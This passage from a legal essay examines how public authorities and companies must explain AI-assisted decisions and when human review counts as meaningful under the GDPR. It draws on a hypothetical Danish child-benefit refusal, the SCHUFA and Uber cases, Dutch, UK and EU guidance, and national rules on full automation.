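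Parent A's caseworker has more to go on than an official who sees a hit on an unsuspected traveller, because the municipality has medical and school reports and a legal test that the caseworker can apply without the program. If the caseworker applies the test and concludes that the child's difficulties are not grave, that assessment determines the decision, and it does not matter that nobody can follow the program's calculation. If the caseworker just read "not serious" and signed, the missing-knowledge argument applies in full. An opaque program leaves the reasons incomplete only to the extent that the reviewer relies on it.

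### Inquiring before signing

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, addresses the gap that Article 22C leaves when a person is meaningfully involved in a decision that AI has materially influenced. Huq proposes to fill part of it with the *Tameside* duty, an English common-law duty to inquire, which would govern what an official must find out before relying on a program.

Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Time was short, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the council's decision unreasonable and directed it to carry out the original plan. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question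 and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could carry out a reasonably satisfactory selection without their help. Lord Diplock concluded that he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq argues that if AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. An official who knows what the program recommended, but not how well it assesses children's illnesses, has much the same problem as the minister.

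In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court explained that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. A court will find a breach only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the necessary information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more important information about the system becomes to a rational decision.

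Courts could adopt Huq's solution without changing the law, but an applicant would still have to show that the authority's inquiries were irrational, perhaps without knowing what it had asked its supplier. The law firm Browne Jacobson is already warning authorities about the risk of such a challenge. Its *AI in local decision making* links the *Tameside* duty to decisions based on inputs whose origin, relevance or quality the authority cannot explain.

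If Parent A lived in England and claimed a similar benefit there, the council might have to find out whether anyone had tested the program on comparable illnesses. If the program had agreed with a panel of specialists in 95 out of 100 test cases, that would help the council show that it had acted rationally. But Parent A would learn nothing from this about the child, whose case might be one on which the program and the specialists would disagree. An authority can know how reliable a system is without knowing why it produced a particular output, so it could satisfy *Tameside* and still be unable to explain the refusal.

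### Reasons written after the result

The third argument applies even if the letter looks complete:

1. The stated reasons must be a true account of what led to the decision.
2. A reviewer who accepts an output and then looks for grounds may choose grounds that had no influence on the result.
3. Those grounds may still be enough to justify the result in law.
4. Therefore a letter can contain a full legal justification and still breach the duty to give reasons.

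Galetta and Hofmann warn that when software reconstructs a possible reason for an opaque system's output, the "real" considerations behind the decision may differ from those that developers trained the software to treat as legitimate. A caseworker who starts from "not serious" and searches the file for support is also reconstructing a reason.

In Parent A's case, the program might have learned that municipalities often refused parents with high incomes, and proposed a refusal partly for that reason. The caseworker accepts the proposal and writes that the child attends school on most days and needs little help at home. Both statements are true and may well justify a refusal. Parent A spends weeks collecting evidence of absences from school, although attendance had no influence on the result. Nobody could tell from the letter that the result depended partly on the parent's income, which has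 no bearing on whether the child's illness is serious.

Reasons can be true even if someone wrote them after seeing a proposal. Caseworkers also get ideas from colleagues and earlier cases. If a caseworker tests a proposal against the file and the statute and adopts it because it passes, the reasons truthfully explain why the municipality adopted it. One way to tell whether a stated reason was genuine is to ask what the caseworker would have done if the facts had been different. For example, attendance was a genuine ground if the caseworker would have rejected the proposal on learning that the child missed school on most days, but not if the caseworker would have signed anyway.

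On this understanding, the truthfulness argument is compatible with much of the Copenhagen position. Olsen and colleagues say that an explanation needs to cover how people interact with an algorithm's output, not how the algorithm works inside. Some facts about what caused the decision therefore matter, though the comparison with brain activity makes this easy to overlook. For example, the truth of the reasons depends on whether the caseworker assessed the proposal or merely clicked "approve".

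### How much of the automated part belongs in the reasons

Olsen and colleagues support greater transparency in general but object to making it a condition for using AI in public administration. In their view, Parent A's letter would need to include nothing more than it would if a caseworker had written it alone.

In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck (2022) examine whether the duty to give reasons can work when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions. They conclude that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that neither EU data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled these gaps. They are less confident than the Copenhagen researchers that existing law is enough, but their conclusion is not a demand that authorities open their algorithms. They wrote before the EU adopted the final AI Act, which includes Article 86.

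Galetta and Hofmann argue that when an authority uses an automated tool of any kind, it should disclose this in the reasons for its decision and give fuller reasons than it would for a traditional decision. They want the authority to state what information it took into account, how it processed that information, and how the system's output influenced the outcome. They rely partly on the duty of care in EU law, which requires an authority to show that it based its decision on the most complete, accurate and reliable information possible.

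They do not ask for a general account of the system's logic in every case. Such an account may sometimes be appropriate, but they think EU law does not require it as such. They are unimpressed by early experience with the French rule on algorithms, because knowing the details of a system may not help a person understand the decision in their own case.

Part of their proposal is difficult to apply. They want decision-makers to show how they weighted the data, but they also accept that it is impossible in principle to establish how a deep learning algorithm evaluates the data it processes. If decision-makers must show the algorithm's weighting, an authority could not use deep learning for such decisions at all. If the caseworker's weighting is enough, the authority can describe how much importance the caseworker gave to the doctor's letter, the school's report and the program's proposal. This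 second reading would bring them close to the Copenhagen researchers, who are interested in how people interact with an output.

Mike (2026) argues that explainable AI, meaning techniques that show what influenced an output, is legally necessary for people to contest fully automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Mike adds that it is insufficient without other safeguards, including genuine human oversight. This contradicts the view that nobody has to look inside the algorithm, but only for decisions that Article 22 covers. Mike's argument would not apply if Parent A's caseworker had made a genuine assessment.

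Galetta and Hofmann would require a few sentences in Parent A's letter that the Copenhagen researchers would not. The sentences would say that a program had proposed the refusal, which documents and registers it had used, and how the caseworker had assessed the proposal. Galetta and Hofmann's argument rests on EU law, which does not govern a purely Danish benefit, so it does not oblige the municipality to add them. The municipality should probably add them anyway, because they take little work to write if it has kept a record, and Parent A might notice from them that the program had used an old hospital report.

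### Are human reasons any better?

People rationalize too, as when a caseworker refuses an application because its tone was irritating and then cites the statute. Olsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could show that algorithms obscure the "real" reasons for a decision more than humans do. They suggest that algorithms may even obscure them less, because an appellant can challenge the relevance of a piece of input data, the factors missing from the model, its past performance and the causal relationships it supposedly reflects.

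This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete causal history of a machine-assisted decision, since no caseworker could provide one either, but it is a poor defence of rubber-stamping. An appeal reviewer can question a caseworker who assessed the file and test the answers against the evidence, even if the caseworker is evasive, whereas a caseworker who only approved an output has no assessment to defend. The supposed advantage for appellants also depends on their knowing the inputs, the model and its past performance, which they can learn only if the authority discloses them. The Copenhagen researchers do not think the duty to give reasons requires that disclosure.

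Software can also repeat a hidden reason far more often than a person can. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams lists the scalability of errors among the challenges for administrative law. An irritable caseworker affects only their own applicants, but a program that has learned to disfavour certain parents can affect everyone who applies.

The other reply, from Olsen and colleagues, concerns quality. They argue that rubber-stamping is a problem if it creates false confidence in a decision, and that it does so only if the program's drafts are legally worse than what the reviewers would have written. On their argument, nobody is worse off if the program's drafts are at least as good. They would compare the two kinds of draft with an "administrative Turing test", in which a senior official judges drafts without knowing who or what wrote them.

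This argument has some force, because the municipal letters that Ankestyrelsen reviewed did not set a high standard, and a program might easily do better. But in the ADHD case from the same review, the refusal was correct and the board still found the reasons defective. An authority does not meet the duty just by reaching the right result, and someone judging drafts cannot tell from good writing whether the stated grounds influenced the decision. A program that matches caseworkers on average may also handle common illnesses better than they do and rare ones much worse, which would leave a parent whose child has a rare illness worse off.

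### Three kinds of question in one case

How well these replies work depends on what the program contributed. Parent A's claim raises three kinds of question, and the municipality could use software to answer any of them.

If the municipality grants the claim, it must calculate the payment by applying a rule to known facts. Suppose Parent A stays at home full time and previously earned 40,000 kroner a month. At the 2023 level, the payment cannot exceed 34,055 kroner. If the facts are right, the law allows only one result, and Parent A can check it from the income and the ceiling. It makes no difference whether a spreadsheet or a neural network produced the figure, or whether anyone signed it, so both replies succeed in this case.

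Predictions are harder to explain, and the municipality has to estimate whether the child's illness will last a year or more. If the caseworker relies on a doctor's forecast, the letter can cite it, and Parent A can ask for the doctor's grounds or get a second opinion. If the caseworker relies on the program's forecast, that forecast is evidence against the claim, and leaving it out would make the reasons incomplete. Williams also lists the use of correlation instead of causation as a challenge for administrative law. If the program forecasts that the child will recover within eight months because children with similar records did, the forecast may be accurate on average and still give Parent A nothing specific to this child to dispute.

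The reply about quality partly works for predictions. If tests showed that the program was better than doctors at forecasting how long an illness would last, the municipality would have a good reason to consult it. The letter would then have to disclose the forecast, what it was based on and how often such forecasts are wrong. The reply about rationalization does not help, because the caseworker has no grounds for the forecast, good or bad. The caseworker also has no means of checking the forecast, so their signature adds nothing to it.

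Judging whether the illness is "serious" involves weighing how it affects the child's daily life. A skilled drafter could often write a convincing letter for either answer on the same facts, so the quality of the draft is especially weak evidence of why the municipality refused. Wider discretion also calls for more detailed reasons. Olsen and colleagues find wide support for this principle in German case law and scholarship, and EU law has a similar one. In *Balajigari* (2019), which Huq cites, the Court of Appeal in England held that wider discretion also makes it more important for the authority to have the relevant information. The reply about quality fails for this kind of question, and the reply about rationalization succeeds only if the caseworker really weighed the child's difficulties and was prepared to reach a different answer from the program's.

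A municipality cannot avoid these demands by describing a judgement as the application of a rule. Galetta and Hofmann think it is almost impossible to clearly distinguish true discretion from the other kinds of openness in legal language. Even calculating the payment could require judgement if Parent A's income had varied and the municipality had to decide which months were representative.

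## Testing whether the human's involvement counts in law

A refusal can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if Parent A's caseworker genuinely assesses the program's proposal rather than just signing it. The GDPR does not specify how much the caseworker has to do. Regulators and courts have worked this out case by case, largely in disputes about credit scores and ride-hailing drivers.

The legal test starts from guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines as saying that an organization "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) cites another requirement from the guidelines, that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the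 decision.

Someone assessing a process can ask five questions in this order:

1. Did a person act before the decision took effect?
2. Could that person depart from the system's output?
3. Did they have information beyond the output, and the competence to use it?
4. Did they have enough time?
5. Did they ever depart from the output?

If nobody acted in time, or the person had no power to change the result, the decision is fully automated. Otherwise, an assessor has to weigh together how much information and time the person had and how often they actually departed from the system's output.

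### Finding the decision

None of these questions makes sense until the assessor knows which act is the decision. That can be unclear when one organization calculates a score and another acts on it.

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and the court hearing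 her appeal referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" if the score was insufficient, and the CJEU concluded that the score therefore played "a determining role".

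If the bank's refusal had counted as the only decision, SCHUFA would not have had to tell OQ about the logic of her score, and the bank generally could not have told her because it did not know.

A loan officer who reviews the application afterwards cannot make the credit score any less automated. The officer's work still matters, because a bank that often lends to people with poor scores is not drawing strongly on those scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. Another agency could therefore try to show that the lenders it supplies treat a poor score as one consideration among several.

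The Court's case involved three parties. A municipality that runs its own program controls both the output and the final decision, so the same gap does not arise, and an assessor can directly examine what the caseworker does. It would be different if the municipality bought illness-severity scores from an independent company and refused nearly everyone with a low score. The company might then be making automated decisions about children it had never heard from, even if a caseworker signed every letter.

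### Acting before the decision takes effect

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a fine of 824.99 million euros against Uber for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began when a human rights organization took a complaint from 171 French drivers to CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

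According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, or when they temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

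The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers that software was making these decisions. Telling drivers that their account is closed does not meet the GDPR's duty to inform (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies included human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations. It also said that few drivers were affected, and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

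Only some of this concerns human involvement. Whether a person took part in the permanent deactivations is a factual dispute that an appeal could settle in Uber's favour. The length of a suspension affects whether its effect was significant, and the number of drivers affects the size of the fine, but neither shows that a person was involved. PPC Land reported in August that Uber had filed an appeal and was still contesting its Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024, so a final answer may take years. The authority says Uber has stopped the practice.

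Under the authority's approach, a temporary suspension and the permanent ban that may follow it are separate decisions. A person who reviews the file two days after the suspension may be meaningfully involved in the ban, but the driver has already lost two days' income because of a decision nobody reviewed. A municipality would have the same problem if its software stopped Parent A's payments as soon as it detected an irregularity and a caseworker did not check the file until the following week.

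This problem can be hard to spot because regulators use the same terms differently. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, uses "human involvement" only for a person's role while the decision is being made, and "human intervention" for the review that someone can request after a solely automated decision. Only involvement takes a decision outside the rules on full automation. The Dutch authority uses "intervention" for both, so a company that advertises human intervention may be offering only a review after the decision.

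### Authority to depart from the output

A reviewer needs permission to reject the output and a practical way to do so. The Dutch draft gives the example of a manager who receives an automated email about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person but, despite having formal authority over the employee, can't correct the error because nobody has explained how.

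Organizations can also discourage reviewers from using the authority they have. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives strict hierarchies and harsh punishment for mistakes as examples. In another example, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells both the software's designers and the human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often. The assessors can approve any individual claim, but they know they will face consequences if they approve many.

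An assessor should compare the steps a reviewer must take to accept a proposal with the steps needed to reject it. Suppose Parent A's caseworker can confirm "not serious" with one click, but needs a written justification and a team leader's approval to change it. The caseworker has the authority to depart from the proposal, but the municipality has made that authority burdensome to use. The extra steps would be much easier to defend as ordinary quality control if they applied equally to refusals and grants.

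### Information beyond the output

Uber's process for permanently banning drivers included human review, at least on paper, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether that review counted in law. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

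The court nevertheless held that three of the four decisions were fully automated. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the result, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, nothing showed that the checks by the team in Krakow were much more than a symbolic act. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver and used that conversation to decide whether to make the ban permanent. The trade publication TaxiPoint noted that Uber had also not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

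The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute it. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible, so it also rejected the driver's claim to information about the software's logic.

An interview is imperfect proof, because someone can conduct one after already deciding the outcome. But it gives the reviewer information the software did not have, and it usually leaves a record. The protocols described what the Krakow team should have done, whereas the interview took place in this driver's case.

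In March 2021, a lower court, the Amsterdam District Court, had found that Uber's fraud detection involved meaningful human intervention, according to Fountain Court, the London chambers of one of the drivers' lawyers. That judgment and the fourth driver's case show that courts sometimes accept a company's account of its reviewers. After the appeal, though, relying on a description of the process alone would be unwise. The GDPR requires an organization to demonstrate that it complies, and only Uber could have shown what its employees did.

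The Court of Appeal also ruled that day on requests for information about other functions of the Uber and Ola apps. Metikoš, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, lists matching drivers with passengers, calculating fares and scoring drivers for probable fraud. The court granted most of the requests. Because it read the right to this information narrowly, as covering only solely automated decisions, it had to treat the processes involved in the successful requests as such decisions. Eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the court was therefore already willing to consider the calculations that shaped a driver's work as well as final acts such as closing an account.

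An Australian case shows that reviewers can fail to use the extra information available to them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* describes how the country's workplace tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider. Employees had focused on the rider's automated customer rating, which had fallen below 85%, and had not considered the rider's own view. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary". It applied a law against unfair deactivation, under which the test is whether the platform treated the rider fairly, so Uber Eats could not have won merely by proving that a person made the decision.

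Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects reviewers to consider all the relevant data, including facts that the system cannot process, though they do not have to interview everyone. For example, a misplaced comma can make an amount look fraudulent, an address field may be empty because the person has a protected address, and a warehouse worker may have clocked in late after going to the dentist. The authority warns that a decision may still be solely automated if reviewers cannot take such facts into account.

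In its draft, the Dutch authority also says that reviewers should have at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, because without it they would in effect have to repeat the whole assessment. Repeating the assessment may be better anyway for Parent A's caseworker, who can apply the legal test without the program and would clearly be involved in the decision by doing so. Where a case needs both medical and technical expertise, the authority suggests a team instead of a single reviewer.

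### Enough time to use it

No regulator has set a minimum review time. The Dutch authority believes that no amount of time is ideal in every context, but that involvement becomes less meaningful as the time gets shorter. It cites research on social media moderators who had a few seconds to judge each post. The researchers doubted that these workers were really decision-makers.

Suppose Parent A's caseworker must close 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. That leaves an average of seven and a half minutes per file, which might be enough to read the doctor's letter and the school's report, but hardly enough to compare them with the ministry's guidance and consider what is missing. The average can also understate the time available for harder files. If 50 of the files are simple address changes that take two minutes each, the caseworker has 35 minutes for each of the other ten.

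The useful evidence is therefore the time reviewers spend on each type of case, compared with what they had to read. Short times do not always count against an organization. Checking Parent A's payment against the statutory ceiling takes seconds, and taking longer would not make the check more meaningful. But if a reviewer opens a file and eleven seconds later approves a judgement that an illness is not serious, it is hard to believe that the reviewer read it.

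### Whether reviewers ever depart from it

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. It is the easiest of these measures to calculate, but one of the hardest to interpret.

A low rate of disagreement with the system can mean that the system is good, that the reviewers are not paying attention, or both. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarizes the UK regulator's advice from that year that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement is not enough by itself to make decisions solely automated, so evidence of assessment, such as notes on individual cases, becomes important.

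The number of overrides is easier to interpret when the system's error rate is known. If a municipality's program proposes 400 refusals a year, and tests on comparable cases suggest that 5% of such proposals are mistaken, careful reviewers should find about 20 to change. If they change none, either the tests were unrepresentative or the reviewers are missing mistakes. But a small municipality might have only 12 proposed refusals a year. At the same error rate, there is a 54% chance that all 12 are correct, so a year without overrides would be only weak evidence that the reviewers are missing mistakes.

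The overall override rate can also obscure the direction of the changes. Suppose the program proposes 600 grants and 400 refusals, and reviewers change 60 of the 1,000 proposals. If all 60 changes turned a grant into a refusal, reviewers overrode none of the program's refusals, even though the overall rate of 6% looks healthy. The finding in the SCHUFA case concerned what happened after an insufficient score, so an assessor should calculate the rate for unfavourable outputs separately.

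Even a high override rate does not show that reviewers changed the right cases, and an organization that knows the rate is under scrutiny could tell staff to disagree more often. Experiments on how people respond to algorithmic advice give another reason to be cautious about relying on the rate. A sample of overrides and confirmations, each with the reasons the reviewer gave at the time, is better evidence than any override rate.

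### How the written standards differ

The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government summary, lists the guidance's subjects as people, technology, design, process and governance. The guidance is the broadest of the standards because it treats a reviewer's screen, training and workload as part of the legal question. In the consultation draft, for example, the authority warns that a risk score displayed in red can suggest fraud before the reviewer has read anything. The draft was explicitly not a checklist, and not every component applies to every process. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority notes that the guidance does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly, the questions disputed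 in the SCHUFA case.

UK guidance is less settled. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which interprets the new Articles 22A to 22D, is a draft of 31 March that was still not final in August. It will inform a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account where relevant. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) treats the draft as the clearest available indication of what the regulator will accept, namely active review before a decision takes effect. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

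California's shorter test of interpretation, analysis and authority covers the second and third questions well, but omits time and how often the person disagrees. A business could therefore meet the test's wording with reviewers whom the Dutch authority would consider overworked, unless they had too much work to really analyse anything.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, in order to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Like the other postponed rules, these requirements do not apply yet.

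A system can meet Article 14 even if nobody reviews individual decisions, because the article concerns what overseers are able to do. A provider's documents may therefore help a municipality prove that its caseworkers could reject a proposal, but they cannot prove that the caseworker on Parent A's file considered doing so.

Employers will have to deal with these standards soon, since European regulators will examine recruitment decisions in 2027. The UK regulator has already looked at the sector and concluded, in a passage quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, that recruiters need more safeguards than its evidence suggested they had. A common arrangement would fail at the first of the five questions. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully interviews the remaining 100, the recruiter is meaningfully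 involved in those 100 decisions, but nobody is involved in the 900 rejections.

### A checklist with evidence

The table restates the questions as items an organization can document. The last column lists evidence that organizations may offer but that an assessor should not accept on its own.

| Item | Evidence that proves it | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The output does not already determine the result | Figures on what happens after unfavourable outputs, including scores bought from others | A contract that describes the score as advisory |
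| A person acts before the decision takes effect | Time-stamped records showing the review before the letter, suspension or rejection | A right to request a review afterwards |
| The person can depart from the output | A written mandate, a working way to enter another result, and cases in which staff used it | A senior job title |
| The person uses information beyond the output | Case notes that refer to documents, conversations or facts the system did not process | A protocol telling staff to consider other facts |
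| The person is competent | Training records, and sample cases the person decided without the system | A general course on AI |
| The person has enough time | Time spent by type of case, compared with the material in the file | An average across all cases |
| Reviewers depart from the output when they should | Override rate for unfavourable outputs, set against the known error rate, with reasons for a sample of cases | An overall override rate |

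An organization should collect this evidence while it makes the decisions. In the Amsterdam case, Uber could describe its reviewers' duties but could not show what they had done about three particular drivers. A municipality that reconstructs its case notes after a complaint would have much the same problem.

A review that passes every item shows only that the human's involvement counts in law. Parent A's refusal would then be a hybrid decision outside Article 22, but it could still be wrong, and the letter could still fail to explain why the child's illness is not serious.

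## Choosing between human-only, hybrid and fully automated decisions

A genuine review takes time and training, so a municipality has to decide which cases need one. It can have a caseworker judge Parent A's claim without software, have a program draft an answer for a caseworker to assess, or automate the whole process. The choice depends mainly on how much judgement the decision requires and whether anyone can state its true grounds. This choice covers only the first decision, since an authority can handle appeals differently.

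### Deciding without software

Human-only decisions suit cases that are rare, new or unlike one another. A program learns little from a handful of past decisions, and nobody can write rules for circumstances they have not foreseen. The caseworker who decides also writes the letter explaining the decision, so they know the reasons and can state them truthfully.

Olsen and colleagues add that people can adapt. Caseworkers look up earlier decisions, much as a program does, but they interpret them in a wider context. If doctors start to treat an illness differently, a caseworker may realize that an old refusal is no longer a good guide. Practice can therefore change while the statute stays the same. But the researchers say caseworkers also respond to how resources are allocated, which the legislation doesn't mention. A caseworker who becomes stricter because the budget is running out is unlikely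 to say so in the decision letter.

More often, the letter says too little. A Danish couple with cerebral palsy applied for artificial insemination, and the authority refused without explaining why. The Parliamentary Ombudsman said the authority should have mentioned the disease and how it affected the couple's ability to care for a child. Human-only decisions are also slow to write, and two caseworkers may judge similar children differently.

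### Automating decisions that follow from rules

Italian lawyers call a decision "bound" if the law fixes the outcome once certain conditions are met. Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, points out that such a law has the same if-then structure as a simple program. This makes bound decisions the best candidates for full automation.

The Dutch tax authority has a rule-based program that calculates interest on tax. Its rules are written in a restricted form of Dutch that lawyers can read and a computer can execute. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) presents an added feature for questioning the program. When a taxpayer asks why they owe interest, a support employee enters the question. The system shows the rule that applied, a link to the statute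 and the conditions that the case met, such as an overdue payment. A diagram traces the result back to the data. The paper's framework also covers questions about what would happen if a fact were different and how to obtain another result.

The reasons given for a rule-based program's decision can be both complete and true, because they can state the exact conditions the program applied. The legal explanation is then the same as the causal explanation. The two rarely match for a neural network, and whether they match for a caseworker depends on the caseworker's honesty and memory.

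Suppose the authority instead required an employee to approve each interest bill. With hundreds of bills a day, the employee would have no time to recalculate them, so the taxpayer would receive an unchecked figure with the employee's name on it. This hybrid decision would be worse than the fully automated one. The authority would do better to have the employee talk to taxpayers who have questions, as in the Dutch design.

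A generated explanation is still only as reliable as the program's rules and data. The Dutch experts check whether the program uses every element, whether every variable receives a value and whether any rules contradict each other, but a rule could pass all three checks and still misstate the law.

Iorio describes a case from 2017, when the Italian education ministry used a private company's algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to schools. The algorithm malfunctioned and ranked some teachers above others with better scores. When teachers asked to see how it worked, the ministry replied that it had no administrative document to show them, only source code protected by intellectual property law. The teachers went to court and won access, but Iorio notes that reading source code does not make the legal reasoning understandable. A generated statement of each teacher's score, preferences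 and place in the ranking would have been more useful and might have exposed the error on the first day.

### National limits on full automation

Even where a program could produce good reasons, the law may not allow an authority to rely on it alone. The GDPR limits fully automated decisions, and several countries have limits of their own.

Section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017 if another legal provision permits the automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. One such provision, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets the regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically and also excludes discretionary decisions. Olsen and colleagues report that, according to the German parliament's commentary on section 35a, discretionary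 cases still require human involvement. They consider the ban on fully automating such cases too strict and would prefer a law that leaves room for innovation.

The ban may be narrower than it looks. In German law, discretion is a choice between legal consequences, whereas "serious" is a vague condition for a single consequence. Courts usually review in full how an authority applied a vague condition, and they recognize a margin of assessment only in special areas such as exam grades. So section 35a might not bar full automation of a German version of Parent A's claim, even though deciding it takes judgement. But Germany has a separate rule for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which permits full automation only if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. This test is more useful for Parent A because it depends on the child's circumstances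 rather than the category of legal power.

France banned decisions based solely on automated processing in 1978 and relaxed the ban in 2018. The Constitutional Council upheld the change on 12 June 2018 but set limits. An authority may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation, if the authority would have to keep the algorithm's operating principles secret, or if the processing involves sensitive data. The last limit would rule out a fully automated decision on a claim that depends on a child's health.

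A neural network that is trained once and then left unchanged does not revise its own rules, so the ban on self-revision would not exclude it. But the Council also relied on the authority's duty to explain fully automated decisions in detail. This would be very difficult with a large network, so the duty may exclude more systems than the ban does. Both limits apply only when an authority relies exclusively on an algorithm, so it can avoid them by involving a person in the decision. Enforcement was weak at first, and Olsen and colleagues reported in 2019 that few French authorities gave people the required information about algorithms. From July 2020, failing to provide this information would invalidate a decision, but only if it was fully automated.

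In Italy the courts acted before the legislature. In judgment 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, approved of automation because it can make administration more efficient. It required that people be able to know the algorithm, so the technical rule must be translated into language that citizens and judges understand. Courts must also be able to review the algorithm fully. The program must not exercise discretion, so its developers have to provide an answer in advance for every possible case. Officials can exercise discretion only earlier, when they choose the software.

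The court became somewhat more open in judgment 881 of 2020, which Iorio reads as cautiously accepting machine learning even for discretionary decisions. Iorio does not think it would be appropriate to use machine learning generally. The case law also requires a human who can confirm or reject the output and prohibits discriminatory results. Iorio would accept human involvement that comes only when a court examines the decision, but the requirement for human involvement would then exclude almost nothing, since people can challenge any administrative decision in court.

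Italy's Law 132 of 2025 is stricter about AI. Article 14 allows public authorities to use AI only to support their decisions, and a person keeps the power to decide and sole responsibility for the result. Authorities must also let people know how the AI works and keep its use traceable. Authorities that use machine learning therefore need a hybrid process. The law uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI, so a program that only executes rules written by people probably still falls under the older case law.

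In Austria, by contrast, a government bill would create a general basis for fully automated written decisions, according to an impact assessment published by the Austrian Parliament. Authorities would have to check continually that these decisions were lawful and list online the matters they decide this way, according to the text Parliament published. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, wants a mandatory public consultation before ministries select matters for automation.

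The digital rights group epicenter.works opposes general automation. In an open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), it urged the parliamentary committee due to debate the bill that autumn to be cautious, citing recent mistakes by the government's own AI assistant. In an annex, the group recommends that an official take the final decision, with full automation only in narrow exceptions. It points out that a citizen would have two weeks to challenge a faulty decision, while the authority would have two months to withdraw it on its own initiative. This criticism of the time limits is fair, but for a simple fee notice, a longer time to object and a clear calculation would probably protect people better than an official's approval.

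### Is there a right to a human decision?

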